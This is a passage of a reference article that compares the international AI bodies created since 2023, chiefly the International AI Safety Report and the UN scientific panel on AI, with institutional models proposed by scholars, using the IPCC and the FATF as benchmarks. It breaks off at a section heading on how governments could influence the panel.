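# How the international AI bodies created since 2023 match the institutional models scholars proposed

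## Which institutional models did scholars describe in 2023, and how can a real body be tested against them?

International AI governance is the rules, agreements and organisations through which states and companies try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Until 2023, older organisations did most of this work. The OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, had published AI principles, and the international standards bodies had begun work on technical standards. Then, as AI systems improved quickly, scholars, former world leaders and the heads of AI companies began to propose new institutions, usually modelled on existing ones for climate science, nuclear energy or aviation. Governments have since set up several new bodies.

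The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is an expert assessment of what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Institute network) links government offices that test advanced AI. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts, in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance. Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs, AI organisations publish answers about how they apply a voluntary code of conduct agreed by the G7 group of large economies.

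Two works from 2023 provide terms for comparing these five bodies with what scholars had proposed. Each offers a typology, a scheme that sorts real or proposed institutions by what they do. A function is a single task that an institution performs, such as assessing evidence, setting standards or monitoring compliance. A model is a type of institution that groups functions that go well together, and scholars usually illustrate it with an existing organisation.

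### The Ho typology: eight functions, four models

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) first identified tasks, then asked what sort of organisation might perform them. They argued for international action mainly because AI products and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders, so a state with good rules at home is still exposed to whatever other states allow. They also worried that private developers would neglect poorer societies, and that governments afraid of falling behind their rivals would regulate too lightly.

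"International Institutions for Advanced AI" identifies eight functions that international institutions could perform, in two groups. Four concern science and technology: conducting or supporting AI safety research; building consensus on opportunities and risks; developing frontier AI (the most capable systems); and distributing these systems or enabling access to them. The other four concern rulemaking and enforcement: setting safety norms and standards; helping others implement them; monitoring compliance through audits, certificates or licences; and controlling inputs such as computing power, data and the AI models themselves.

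In a table, they rated the eight functions against four goals (spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development, and managing geopolitical risk), marking each pairing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Building consensus and setting standards each get a "yes" for two goals. Monitoring compliance and controlling inputs each get a "yes" only for managing geopolitical risk, and a "maybe" for ensuring safe development. Safety research gets one "maybe" and no "yes", which is a little surprising, since one of the four models exists to do it.

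They found that no institution was doing most of these jobs in mid-2023. The OECD, the G7, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative) and the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) had begun work on consensus. The standards organisations ISO and IEC were writing standards. American, Japanese and Dutch export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were the closest thing to control of inputs. They found very little implementation support, oversight or certification.

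Ho and colleagues proposed four models to fill the gaps. One, a Commission on Frontier AI, would convene experts to assess the evidence and give governments a shared account of it. Its main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), though they also cite the panels that assess biodiversity and the ozone layer. They warned that research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, whereas 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers for a recent IPCC assessment. AI also had no discipline as robust as climate science to limit the influence of political interests. Wide geographic representation would make a Commission more legitimate but might make it harder for members to agree on anything of substance. Ho and colleagues also wondered whether the pace of change called for lighter advisory panels with less official standing.

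The Advanced AI Governance Organization carries the heaviest load. It would set international standards, help states put them into practice and possibly check whether they comply. Its precedents come from three fields:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for civil aviation, and states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack its certification.
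- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to verify that states are not diverting material to weapons.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews how well countries apply them.

These three intrude on states to very different degrees. Ho and colleagues ranked types of monitoring by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The FATF and ICAO go further by checking that a jurisdiction has adopted the right rules and, in some cases, that it enforces them. In the most intrusive, an agency would detect and inspect large data centres, working partly like IAEA inspectors. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree to it.

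They raised three practical difficulties with this model. International standard-setting is slow, while frontier AI develops quickly. States need a reason to join, which might be access to AI technology or computing power, or the threat that members will refuse imports from countries without a certificate. The organisation's scope is also hard to set. Billions of people already use AI, so somebody has to decide which systems are dangerous enough to fall under the organisation, and frontier models soon become outdated and widely available.

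The Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international public-private partnership that acquires or develops advanced AI and gets it to people whom the market serves badly. The obvious precedent is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for vaccination programmes in low-income countries. The comparison is imperfect because general-purpose AI is dual-use, and a body that spreads its benefits widely may also spread dangerous abilities. Ho and colleagues also doubted that access alone would do much for societies short of infrastructure, training and local businesses able to use the technology.

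Their remaining model, the AI Safety Project, would recruit leading researchers and give them computing power, engineers and access to companies' models to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. The precedent is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European states founded and run jointly. The main difficulty is access to models, because companies guard them as trade secrets and a researcher with deep access could copy one. Some work, such as designing evaluations, needs only an ordinary outside user's access. Studying a model's inner workings requires its internal parameters, though perhaps not those of the newest system. Recruitment is also a problem because each researcher who joined the project might be one fewer inside the companies that build frontier AI. They suggested dual appointments as a remedy.

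Ho and colleagues called these models idealised. Existing or new organisations could fill the roles, and one institution could fill several. For instance, a Commission and a Safety Project would combine naturally.

### The Maas-Villalobos typology: seven models

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed other people's designs, including the four models of the Ho typology, rather than proposing their own. They gathered 49 proposals for new AI institutions, 35 existing organisations that writers often cite as examples, and 24 that writers rarely cite but that Maas and Villalobos found promising. They defined "institution" broadly enough to cover treaty organisations, small treaty secretariats and informal groupings of states such as the G7, so a real body can be included in the comparison even if it has no treaty. They left out proposals to apply or adapt existing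 institutions, but cautioned that states had recently tended to prefer this approach.

Their seven models range roughly from discussion to action. A scientific consensus-building body gives states a shared knowledge base but does not recommend regulation. The IPCC is the standard precedent. For AI, Mulgan and others proposed a Global AI Observatory that would keep a database of incidents and a register of crucial AI systems, and publish an annual report. When states broadly accept that a problem exists, a political consensus-building and norm-setting body helps them agree on a response. The regular conferences of the parties to the UN climate convention are an example. For AI, Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International AI Organisation, based in a neutral country, that would at first rely on soft law, meaning rules or commitments that states or companies accept without legal obligation.

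Some institutions that coordinate policy and regulation regulate a technology directly and expect states to follow their rules. Others harmonise national policies, help with implementation, or certify industries and jurisdictions. ICAO is one example of this model. Another is a proposal by Trager and others, which also uses the name International AI Organization, for a body that would certify countries rather than companies. Countries would face trade barriers if they lacked a certificate or if their supply chains included AI from uncertified places.

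A particularly large share of proposals call for a body that enforces standards or restrictions through bans, licences, export-control lists, inspection and the tracking of key materials. The IAEA is a common precedent, and a good part of the literature amounts to a call for an "IAEA for AI". In 2023, Altman and others at OpenAI proposed one version, an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Critics mostly attack the nuclear analogy, arguing that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems the way they safeguard nuclear material.

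There were few proposals for a stabilisation and emergency response body, which would aim to keep a new technology, or an accident with it, from upsetting social stability or international peace. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, in which central bankers, finance ministries and regulators watch for threats to the financial system. The new board would coordinate national regulators and could also take charge of open-source AI, with power to censor uploads of highly dangerous models.

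The model of international joint research follows the precedent of CERN. Slusallek's "CERN for AI" would be an open scientific collaboration in which data and knowledge move freely. Miotti's "Multilateral AGI Consortium" falls under the same model but is nearly the opposite of Slusallek's proposal. It would run the world's only facility for the most advanced AI, while a global moratorium would stop everyone else from building systems above a set threshold of computing power. The last model, the distribution of benefits or access, follows Gavi or, where the technology is dangerous, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, which states may draw on under conditions. Stafford and Trager proposed a bargain of this kind for AI, in which the leading states share technology with states that have no realistic hope of catching up, and those states leave the race.

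Maas and Villalobos concluded that most of these proposals are vague and do not specify the attributes the new institution would need. This seriously limits any comparison with real bodies, because a body's voting rules or budget cannot be checked against a proposal that never mentions them.

### Where the two typologies line up

Maas and Villalobos discussed all four models of the Ho typology, so part of the match between the two schemes comes from them. The table also lists the functions from the Ho typology that fall under each of the seven models, based on the definitions in both works.

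| Maas-Villalobos model | Ho model in the same place | Ho functions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI | Build consensus on opportunities and risks |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | None | Set norms, in non-binding form |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards; support implementation |
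| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Monitor compliance; control inputs |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | None | None |
| International joint research | AI Safety Project | Conduct safety research; develop frontier AI |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribute and enable access |

The Governance Organization appears twice because it both coordinates and enforces. A body could coordinate well without ever inspecting anything, and a single verdict on the whole model would hide that, so it is better to test the two functions separately. The Collaborative also spans two categories, though less visibly. Maas and Villalobos put it under distribution, but it might also develop AI systems, a function that belongs under joint research.

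Two rows have no Ho model because Ho and colleagues gave no institution the job of handling emergencies and described no purely political forum. Only the Maas-Villalobos typology therefore offers a model to compare with the Global Dialogue.

### How the IPCC works

Both typologies treat the IPCC as the leading precedent for a scientific body that informs governments, though its procedure is partly political. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and its members are 195 states. The IPCC (2024) describes its assessments as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning they may discuss what a response to climate change would involve but do not tell governments which one to choose. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published research and thousands more review the drafts, but the IPCC does no research of its own.

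An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draw up an outline. Governments then meet in plenary to decide whether to go ahead and to agree the scope, schedule and budget, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. The outline contains little more than chapter titles and indicative bullet points, but De Pryck, in *Governmental approval*, describes the session as a chance for governments to define the report's mandate and scrutinise its terminology, where words can become controversial before anyone has written a chapter.

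Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau then nominate authors. The Bureau, a group of office-holders whom the member governments elect, makes the selection and may also consider people who were not nominated. It tries to balance disciplines, regions and gender, and to mix newcomers with people who have done the work before.

The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it. The authors then write a second draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. Experts and governments review both at the same time. The authors revise again, and governments send one more round of written comments on the summary (IPCC, 2024). Review editors check that the authors have taken every comment into account, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies.

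Delegates then meet and go through the summary line by line until they agree on every sentence, a step that sets the IPCC apart. The report's authors are in the room, and any change must be consistent with the underlying report, so governments can soften, sharpen or delete a statement but cannot insert one that the science does not support. In its factsheet on approval, the IPCC (2024) distinguishes this "approval" from two looser procedures. Governments "adopt" the longer part of a synthesis report section by section. They "accept" the full chapters of a working group's report without discussing them line by line, which means they acknowledge the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view.

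Ho and colleagues regarded line-by-line approval as an option for a Commission that put legitimacy first. The drawback is that governments have many chances to influence the result. *Politics of approval*, a study of the procedure, traces these chances from the election of the Bureau, through the outline, the nomination of authors and the review of drafts, to the approval session. It reports that the final draft often arrives only a day, or even an hour, before that session.

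A full IPCC cycle, which produces a report from each of three working groups and a synthesis, takes roughly six to seven years according to the IEEE's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, or five to seven according to United Nations University's *5 things you need know about IPCC*. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments agreed in January 2024 that its synthesis report would appear in 2029, according to Keating (2026), in *Q&A*.

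Governments have not agreed when the IPCC's working group reports should appear. Some want all three in 2028, in time for the review of global progress that the Paris Agreement requires, while others argue that developing countries need longer to read and approve them. By October 2026, when talks in Addis Ababa collapsed, governments had failed to settle the timeline at six meetings in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). By then they were also disputing the budget. At a resumed online session in December, they agreed a budget for 2027, weeks before the existing one ran out, and postponed the timeline decision until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a working group co-chair, as saying that the work would go on "under very difficult conditions". An AI panel modelled on the IPCC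 would gain authority from governments' consent, but could be delayed in the same way.

### The fit test

Saying that a body "resembles the IPCC" or "is no IAEA" is often unhelpful, because the speaker may have any of several features in mind. This reference introduces a fit test to separate those features. Neither of the two typologies contains the test, and its verdicts are judgements that a reader can dispute one by one. It compares a body with a model on five points.

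1. Function: does the body perform the task or tasks that define the model?
2. Membership: do the same kinds of members take part, and about as many of them?
3. Authority: can the body oblige or press others to act as far as the model envisages?
4. Independence: do the people who choose its staff or experts, set its agenda and approve its output stand at the distance from governments and companies that the model envisages?
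5. Resources: does it have the money and staff that the work needs and, where the model calls for them, computing power and access to AI systems?

On each point, the verdict is "close" if the body matches the model in substance, "partial" if it matches in a weaker or incomplete form, and "none" if the feature is missing. Where scholars left a feature open, this report uses the model's usual precedent instead. A body is "close" overall if it is close on function and on at least two other points. It is "none" overall if it does not perform the function, however similar it is otherwise. Every other body is "partial" overall.

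The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a good test case because it works outside AI and has a long record. Ministers of its member states founded it in 1989. The model to test it against is coordination of policy and regulation.

Nearly every task that Maas and Villalobos assign to a coordinating institution has a counterpart in the FATF's mandate. Under the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the FATF develops international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, promotes their implementation, assesses members through peer reviews, identifies high-risk jurisdictions, and coordinates action to protect the financial system from them.

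WTTL reported that in 2024 ministers welcomed Indonesia as the fortieth member of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and counted more than 200 jurisdictions in its wider network, which promotes the same standards through regional bodies. Forty members therefore set standards that most of the world is expected to follow, whereas ICAO, the aviation precedent, admits almost every state as a member.

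The FATF also matches the model only partly on authority. The legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* points out that the FATF rests on no treaty and that its recommendations are not legally binding. Members still commit to implementing the recommendations in full and to undergoing reviews, which the FATF publishes. Non-member states often adopt the standards too, which Ho and colleagues attribute to self-interest. The FATF therefore puts considerable pressure on states, but the model also includes institutions that can require them to comply.

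The FATF's member states run it through a plenary that decides by consensus, approves the budget, adopts the reports and appoints the president. This would be a poor result on independence for a scientific panel, but it is normal for a coordinating body, since the IAEA also answers to a board of governments. Whether the FATF is independent enough is therefore a close call.

Resources are also a close match, though modest. In the early 2020s the FATF had a budget of €12.9 million and a secretariat of 71, including staff on secondment, according to AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*. That pays for a secretariat that supports peer reviews but would not pay for an inspectorate. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also contribute country assessments and technical help.

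The FATF matches the coordination model closely on three points and partially on two, so the overall verdict is close. This is as expected, because Maas and Villalobos list the FATF as an example of that model, and a test that rejected it would need repair. The two partial matches are more instructive, because they show that a body can coordinate rules across most of the world with a small membership and no treaty. The FATF fits the enforcement model less well. It does a kind of monitoring by reviewing countries and publicly identifying those that fall short, but it issues no licences and inspects no sites, so it matches that model's function only partially.

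### Functions without the matching model

Both typologies are collections of proposals. Ho and colleagues wrote of "possible" institutions and said they were not arguing for their grouping as the most promising one. Maas and Villalobos catalogued what others had suggested and often added objections. Neither group predicted that governments would build these institutions by a certain date. If a model has no counterpart today, that reflects what states have chosen rather than a failed prediction, and the reasons are worth finding.

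Other arrangements can perform a model's functions even where no institution of that kind exists. Export controls on chips limit an input to AI development, but they are the policies of a few states rather than an international institution. Under the Paris Agreement, states report on themselves, which supplies some of what an inspectorate would find out, without inspectors. The fit test therefore covers function separately from the other four points.

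One organisation can also serve as the example for several models. In the Maas-Villalobos typology, the IAEA illustrates coordination, enforcement and, through its fuel bank, the distribution of benefits. Maas and Villalobos cite critics of the nuclear analogy who point out that the agency was founded in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading part in non-proliferation only after the 1968 treaty, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997. It would have fitted the enforcement model much less well in 1958 than it does today, and the AI bodies are younger now than the IAEA was when it adopted its first safeguards document.

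An early AI body also departed from its model. In 2018, France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI modeled on the IPCC, but the plan became the Global Partnership on AI. In 2023, Ho and colleagues listed the Partnership's expert reports among the first efforts to build consensus on AI, while proposing a Commission to build it properly.

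## Is the International AI Safety Report the scientific commission that scholars proposed?

The International AI Safety Report does a good part of what the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed would do, but governments set it up without a treaty or a UN resolution, and they do not approve its text. It came out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, about four months after the proposal. At the summit, 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support an assessment of much the same subject as the Commission's.

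### From Bletchley to the second edition

The summit's chair announced the plan in a short statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Experts would summarise the best existing research on frontier AI and its risks, without producing new material or making policy recommendations. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of Ho's co-authors, to chair the work. The UK's AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat and later described the report as inspired by the IPCC.

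Bengio (2024) published the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit and in time for the next one in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. The writers had finished the text on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced early test results for o3, a model that did much better than any predecessor on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since his colleagues wrote the text.

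By October 2025 the chair, Bengio, and his two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, had decided that a yearly report could not keep up with AI. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they announced a shorter "Key Update" on what AI systems could now do and what that meant for risk. In November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) added a second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on technical safeguards and risk management.

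The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. Such reports become outdated quickly. According to this one, AI agents could by then reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. It was still the latest edition in December 2026.

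The contributor lists show how the project grew. The writer count below includes lead writers and chapter leads, but not the chair, senior advisers or reviewers.

| Edition | Experts in all | Writers | Who nominated the advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 16 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report, January 2025 | 96 | 29 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
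| Second full report, February 2026 | Over 100 | 33 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

### How the chair, the governments and the secretariat divide the work

Under the February 2024 rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the report's scope, who writes it, and its content, down to the wording. He also appoints a group of senior advisers. The secretariat suggests names, but no government elects or vets the writers. In the IPCC, by contrast, governments elect a Bureau, which selects the authors.

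Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that attended Bletchley may nominate one member, and so may the UN. New Zealand joined later, in time for the interim report, and the OECD joined in time for the first full report. In January 2025 the nominees included professors, civil servants, a Sony executive and the heads of research agencies.

The panel meets at least twice for each report, with Bengio presiding, and comments on drafts. The secretariat collates the comments. Where members disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and the chair decides if they cannot find one. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government's nominee can therefore dispute a sentence and record a dissent, but cannot force its removal.

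It is hard to tell how often members have used that right. The interim report has a one-page section headed "Differing views", but neither full edition lists such a section in its contents. The panel may have agreed more, or members may have had less interest in recording objections to a text their governments had not signed.

The 2024 rules formally covered only the first two publications, but the 2026 edition followed a similar process. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The advisory panel, the senior advisers and representatives of companies and civil society groups then reviewed a full draft, and the writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only".

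Eighteen companies were among the reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so firms commented on an assessment of their own products. None of the 33 writers, however, lists a frontier AI developer as an employer. This keeps the companies out of the writing, but it also excludes many of the people who know the newest systems best, because they work for those companies.

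The UK provides most of the institutional support for the report. It commissioned the report and supplies "operational support" through the secretariat, according to a letter from its technology department, DSIT, to a parliamentary committee chair. The 2024 rules require no contribution from any other government. Mila, the Montréal research institute with which Bengio is affiliated, shares the secretariat, and its staff grew from two of the ten members in January 2025 to five of the fourteen a year later.

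According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK will provide the secretariat until countries agree on "a suitable long-term international home". A DSIT press release said that talks under the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the Institute network would inform the choice of home. In February 2026 the secretariat was still at the same British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, and at Mila.

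### Who backed the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated members for the 2026 panel. Nine are in Europe (the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Switzerland and Ukraine), nine in Asia and the Pacific (China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand), four in the Middle East (Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates), four in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico) and three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). The EU, the OECD and the UN also nominated members. All of these countries and organizations had also supported the first full edition. The United States is the only country that supported that edition but is not on the 2026 list.

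The United States dropped out late in the process. In January 2025 its panel member was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. The panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, names Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. In the November 2025 update the number of countries was still 30, but by February 2026 it was 29. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. Its reasons are unclear. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international arrangements more generally, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in the same period.

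A government that backs the Safety Report, however, has only nominated an adviser, who is supposed to promote the findings at home. Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. China's name on the list therefore shows that China took part, but not that Beijing accepts the report's conclusions about, say, the loss of human control over AI.

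The American refusal did less damage than it would have in the IPCC, where one delegation can hold up the approval of a summary. Here the writers published without the United States. American companies went on reviewing drafts, and many of the writers work at American universities. But most of the companies whose systems the report assesses are American, and an assessment is less useful as common ground without the government best placed to act on it.

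### The lighter panel that Ho and colleagues allowed for

The Commission in Ho and colleagues' typology would be an intergovernmental body that establishes a scientific position on the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the dangers. It might cover the use of AI for sustainable development, the effect of regulation on innovation, and who gets the benefits. Because there was little research to assess, it might also organise conferences, publish research agendas and write a common conceptual framework, as the biodiversity panel did.

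They also wanted to keep the experts at a clear distance from policymakers with national interests to defend, although the broad representation they hoped for in the main decision-making bodies would bring the two groups closer.

The scholars were cautious about their own proposal. They considered its objective worthwhile in most circumstances, but thought a Commission might not build scientific consensus effectively, especially if it aimed at broad political representation. They also wrote that the pace of technological change might call for more nimble responses, such as "less institutionalized and politically authoritative scientific advisory panels on advanced AI".

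They did not elaborate on how a lighter panel would work or claim that it would do better than a Commission overall. Still, the phrase fits the Safety Report well. The Safety Report has little institutional structure, only a chair, a few pages of rules and a borrowed secretariat. It has little political authority, because governments neither approve the text nor make commitments based on it. It is also fast by the standards of international science. The interim report took six months, while an IPCC cycle takes five years or more.

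The report's way of handling disagreement also answers the worry that a panel needing everyone's consent might produce nothing, or only what nobody objects to. The 2024 rules require the writers to state where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree. The first full edition came out even though its contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

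With over 100 experts and nominees from 29 countries, the Safety Report is hardly a small advisory panel, and it has kept a good deal of the Commission's breadth. It also still has trouble with speed, as the October 2025 update showed. Even so, it is best understood as the fallback that Ho and colleagues had in mind, on a larger scale than their one sentence suggests, and it gave governments the assessment without their first having to agree on the institution.

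### Scope, host and mandate

The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and it concentrates on their risks. The 2025 edition was not meant to assess all of AI's effects on society, or its benefits. The 2026 edition is narrower. It focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, each of which had its own section in 2025. It also has no direct equivalents of the 2025 sections on market concentration and the divide between countries in AI research.

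Those subjects are more pressing for many governments. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who contributed a foreword to the 2026 edition, wrote that AI safety for India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential.

Bengio replied that careful analysis is especially valuable for frontier risks because the evidence about them is the most uncertain, and that other bodies, such as the UN Panel, can handle the rest. The Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 also covers health, education, the economy and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This division of labour is sensible, but it moves the Safety Report further from the Commission, which was supposed to weigh opportunities and risks together.

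The report's dependence on Britain is a more serious weakness. The British government chose the chair, houses the secretariat and owns the copyright. The institute that supplies most of the secretariat also tests AI systems for the government, so it has its own views on the questions the writers are assessing.

The case for the report's independence rests on its rules, which give Bengio the final word on scope, writers and text. He wrote in both 2024 and 2025 that the government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence", and the UK government likewise says that neither industry nor governments influenced the content. These assurances come from the host and from Bengio, whom it appointed, so they carry less weight than an outsider's would, but the procedure supports them. The rules cannot protect the project itself, however. The Safety Report survived the loss of the United States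 without much trouble, but if a British minister cut the budget, Mila or another government would have to take over most of the secretariat's work.

The report's mandate comes from the governments that the UK invited to Bletchley. More than 160 UN members have no seat on its advisory panel, and Africa has only three seats. The UN Panel has a much stronger claim to speak to everyone because, as the United Nations points out, the General Assembly created it by consensus.

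A report without policy recommendations binds nobody, so it arguably needs less consent than a regulator would. The smaller group also includes China, the UK, France, Japan and South Korea, where much of the relevant research happens, and Ho and colleagues warned that a wider group might agree on less. These are good arguments about the report's quality but weaker ones about its legitimacy, because a government with no say in the scope or the drafts has little reason to treat the findings as its own.

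### Fit test verdict

The fit test compares the Safety Report with the Commission on Frontier AI as follows.

| Point | Commission on Frontier AI | Safety Report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Builds consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Assesses capabilities, risks and safeguards; leaves out most opportunities | Partial |
| Membership | Intergovernmental, with broad geographic representation | 29 countries and three international organisations | Partial |
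| Authority | Official scientific position; no power to compel | No power to compel; governments do not adopt the findings | Partial |
| Independence | Clear buffer between experts and policymakers | Chair controls scope, writers and wording; one government chose the chair | Close |
| Resources | Staff and experts for regular, rigorous assessments | 33 writers and a secretariat of 14, enough for two full editions and two updates; no secure long-term home | Close |

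The Safety Report is a partial match for the Commission overall, and that rating depends on how its function is scored. Ho and colleagues defined the Commission's task as building international understanding of AI's opportunities, its challenges and ways to reduce its risks. The Safety Report covers challenges and risk reduction thoroughly but largely leaves out opportunities. A reader who considers risk assessment the core of the task could rate function as a close match, which would make the overall match close too. The 2026 decision to narrow the report's scope makes that reading harder to defend than it was in 2025.

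## How is the UN scientific panel on AI built, and how far does it follow the climate panel?

The UN Panel covers more of the Commission's job than the Safety Report does. Its experts assess the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, and they get their mandate from the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. Like the IPCC, they review existing research and leave policy choices to governments. The main difference is that governments approve IPCC summaries line by line but have no say over what the Panel writes. They agreed to this arrangement for the Panel only after a dispute.

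### The terms in resolution 79/325

An advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 proposed the panel. Governments accepted the proposal in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and spent eleven months working out the details. The UN General Assembly set them out in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

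The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. The Secretary-General issues an open call, chooses 40 candidates and sends the list to the General Assembly, which appoints them. He has to weigh expertise, discipline, region and gender, and give "due consideration" to people whom member states nominate. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join.

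Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after appointment. The resolution does not require the disclosures to be published and sets no procedure for judging them, which later became a problem.

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Each year the Panel must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report. The IPCC describes its work in similar terms. The Panel may add thematic briefs on any subject it considers necessary. The co-chairs present the report at the Global Dialogue and can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

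Governments excluded military AI from the Panel's remit. This limit is hard to apply because soldiers, criminals and ordinary programmers can use the same systems. Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel had left out military applications but had covered cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

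They also gave the Panel no new money. The Secretary-General has to provide a secretariat "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions as long as these are public. The members' terms run until February 2029, but the Assembly may decide in its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact whether to continue the arrangement. By then the Panel will probably have published one full annual report.

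### What changed between February and August 2025

The early plans were more ambitious. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which followed consultations with member states in January and February 2025, proposed that the Panel anticipate future developments, issue early warnings about fast-moving technologies and start targeted research on gaps in countries' capacity. A selection committee would oversee nominations. The Panel would publish in all six official UN languages, and the Global Dialogue could suggest subjects for it to assess.

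By the second revised draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, negotiators had dropped all of this and reduced the Panel's job to synthesising and analysing existing research. They recorded no reasons in the drafts. The change brought the Panel closer to the IPCC, which also does no research of its own, and left the Panel with no duty to warn anyone between reports. The United Nations' *FAQ* still describes the Panel as an "early-warning system".

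While the tasks shrank, the rules on membership grew stricter. The changes are easiest to follow side by side.

| Rule | Second revision | Third revision, June 2025 | Fourth revision, July 2025 | Final text, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Cap on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
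| UN employees | No rule | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Nominations from member states | Due consideration | Due consideration | No mention | Due consideration |
| Exchanges with the General Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |

The United Nations' third revision made disclosure compulsory but dropped the previous draft's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. From June onwards, the text referred simply to conflicts of interest. The conflicts that critics have since raised are perceived ones.

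In July, the fourth revision of the UN's draft text removed any reference to candidates put forward by member states, but the reference came back in August. This wording concerned how much governments should influence the choice of experts, which was part of the hardest argument in the negotiations.

### The argument over a channel for governments

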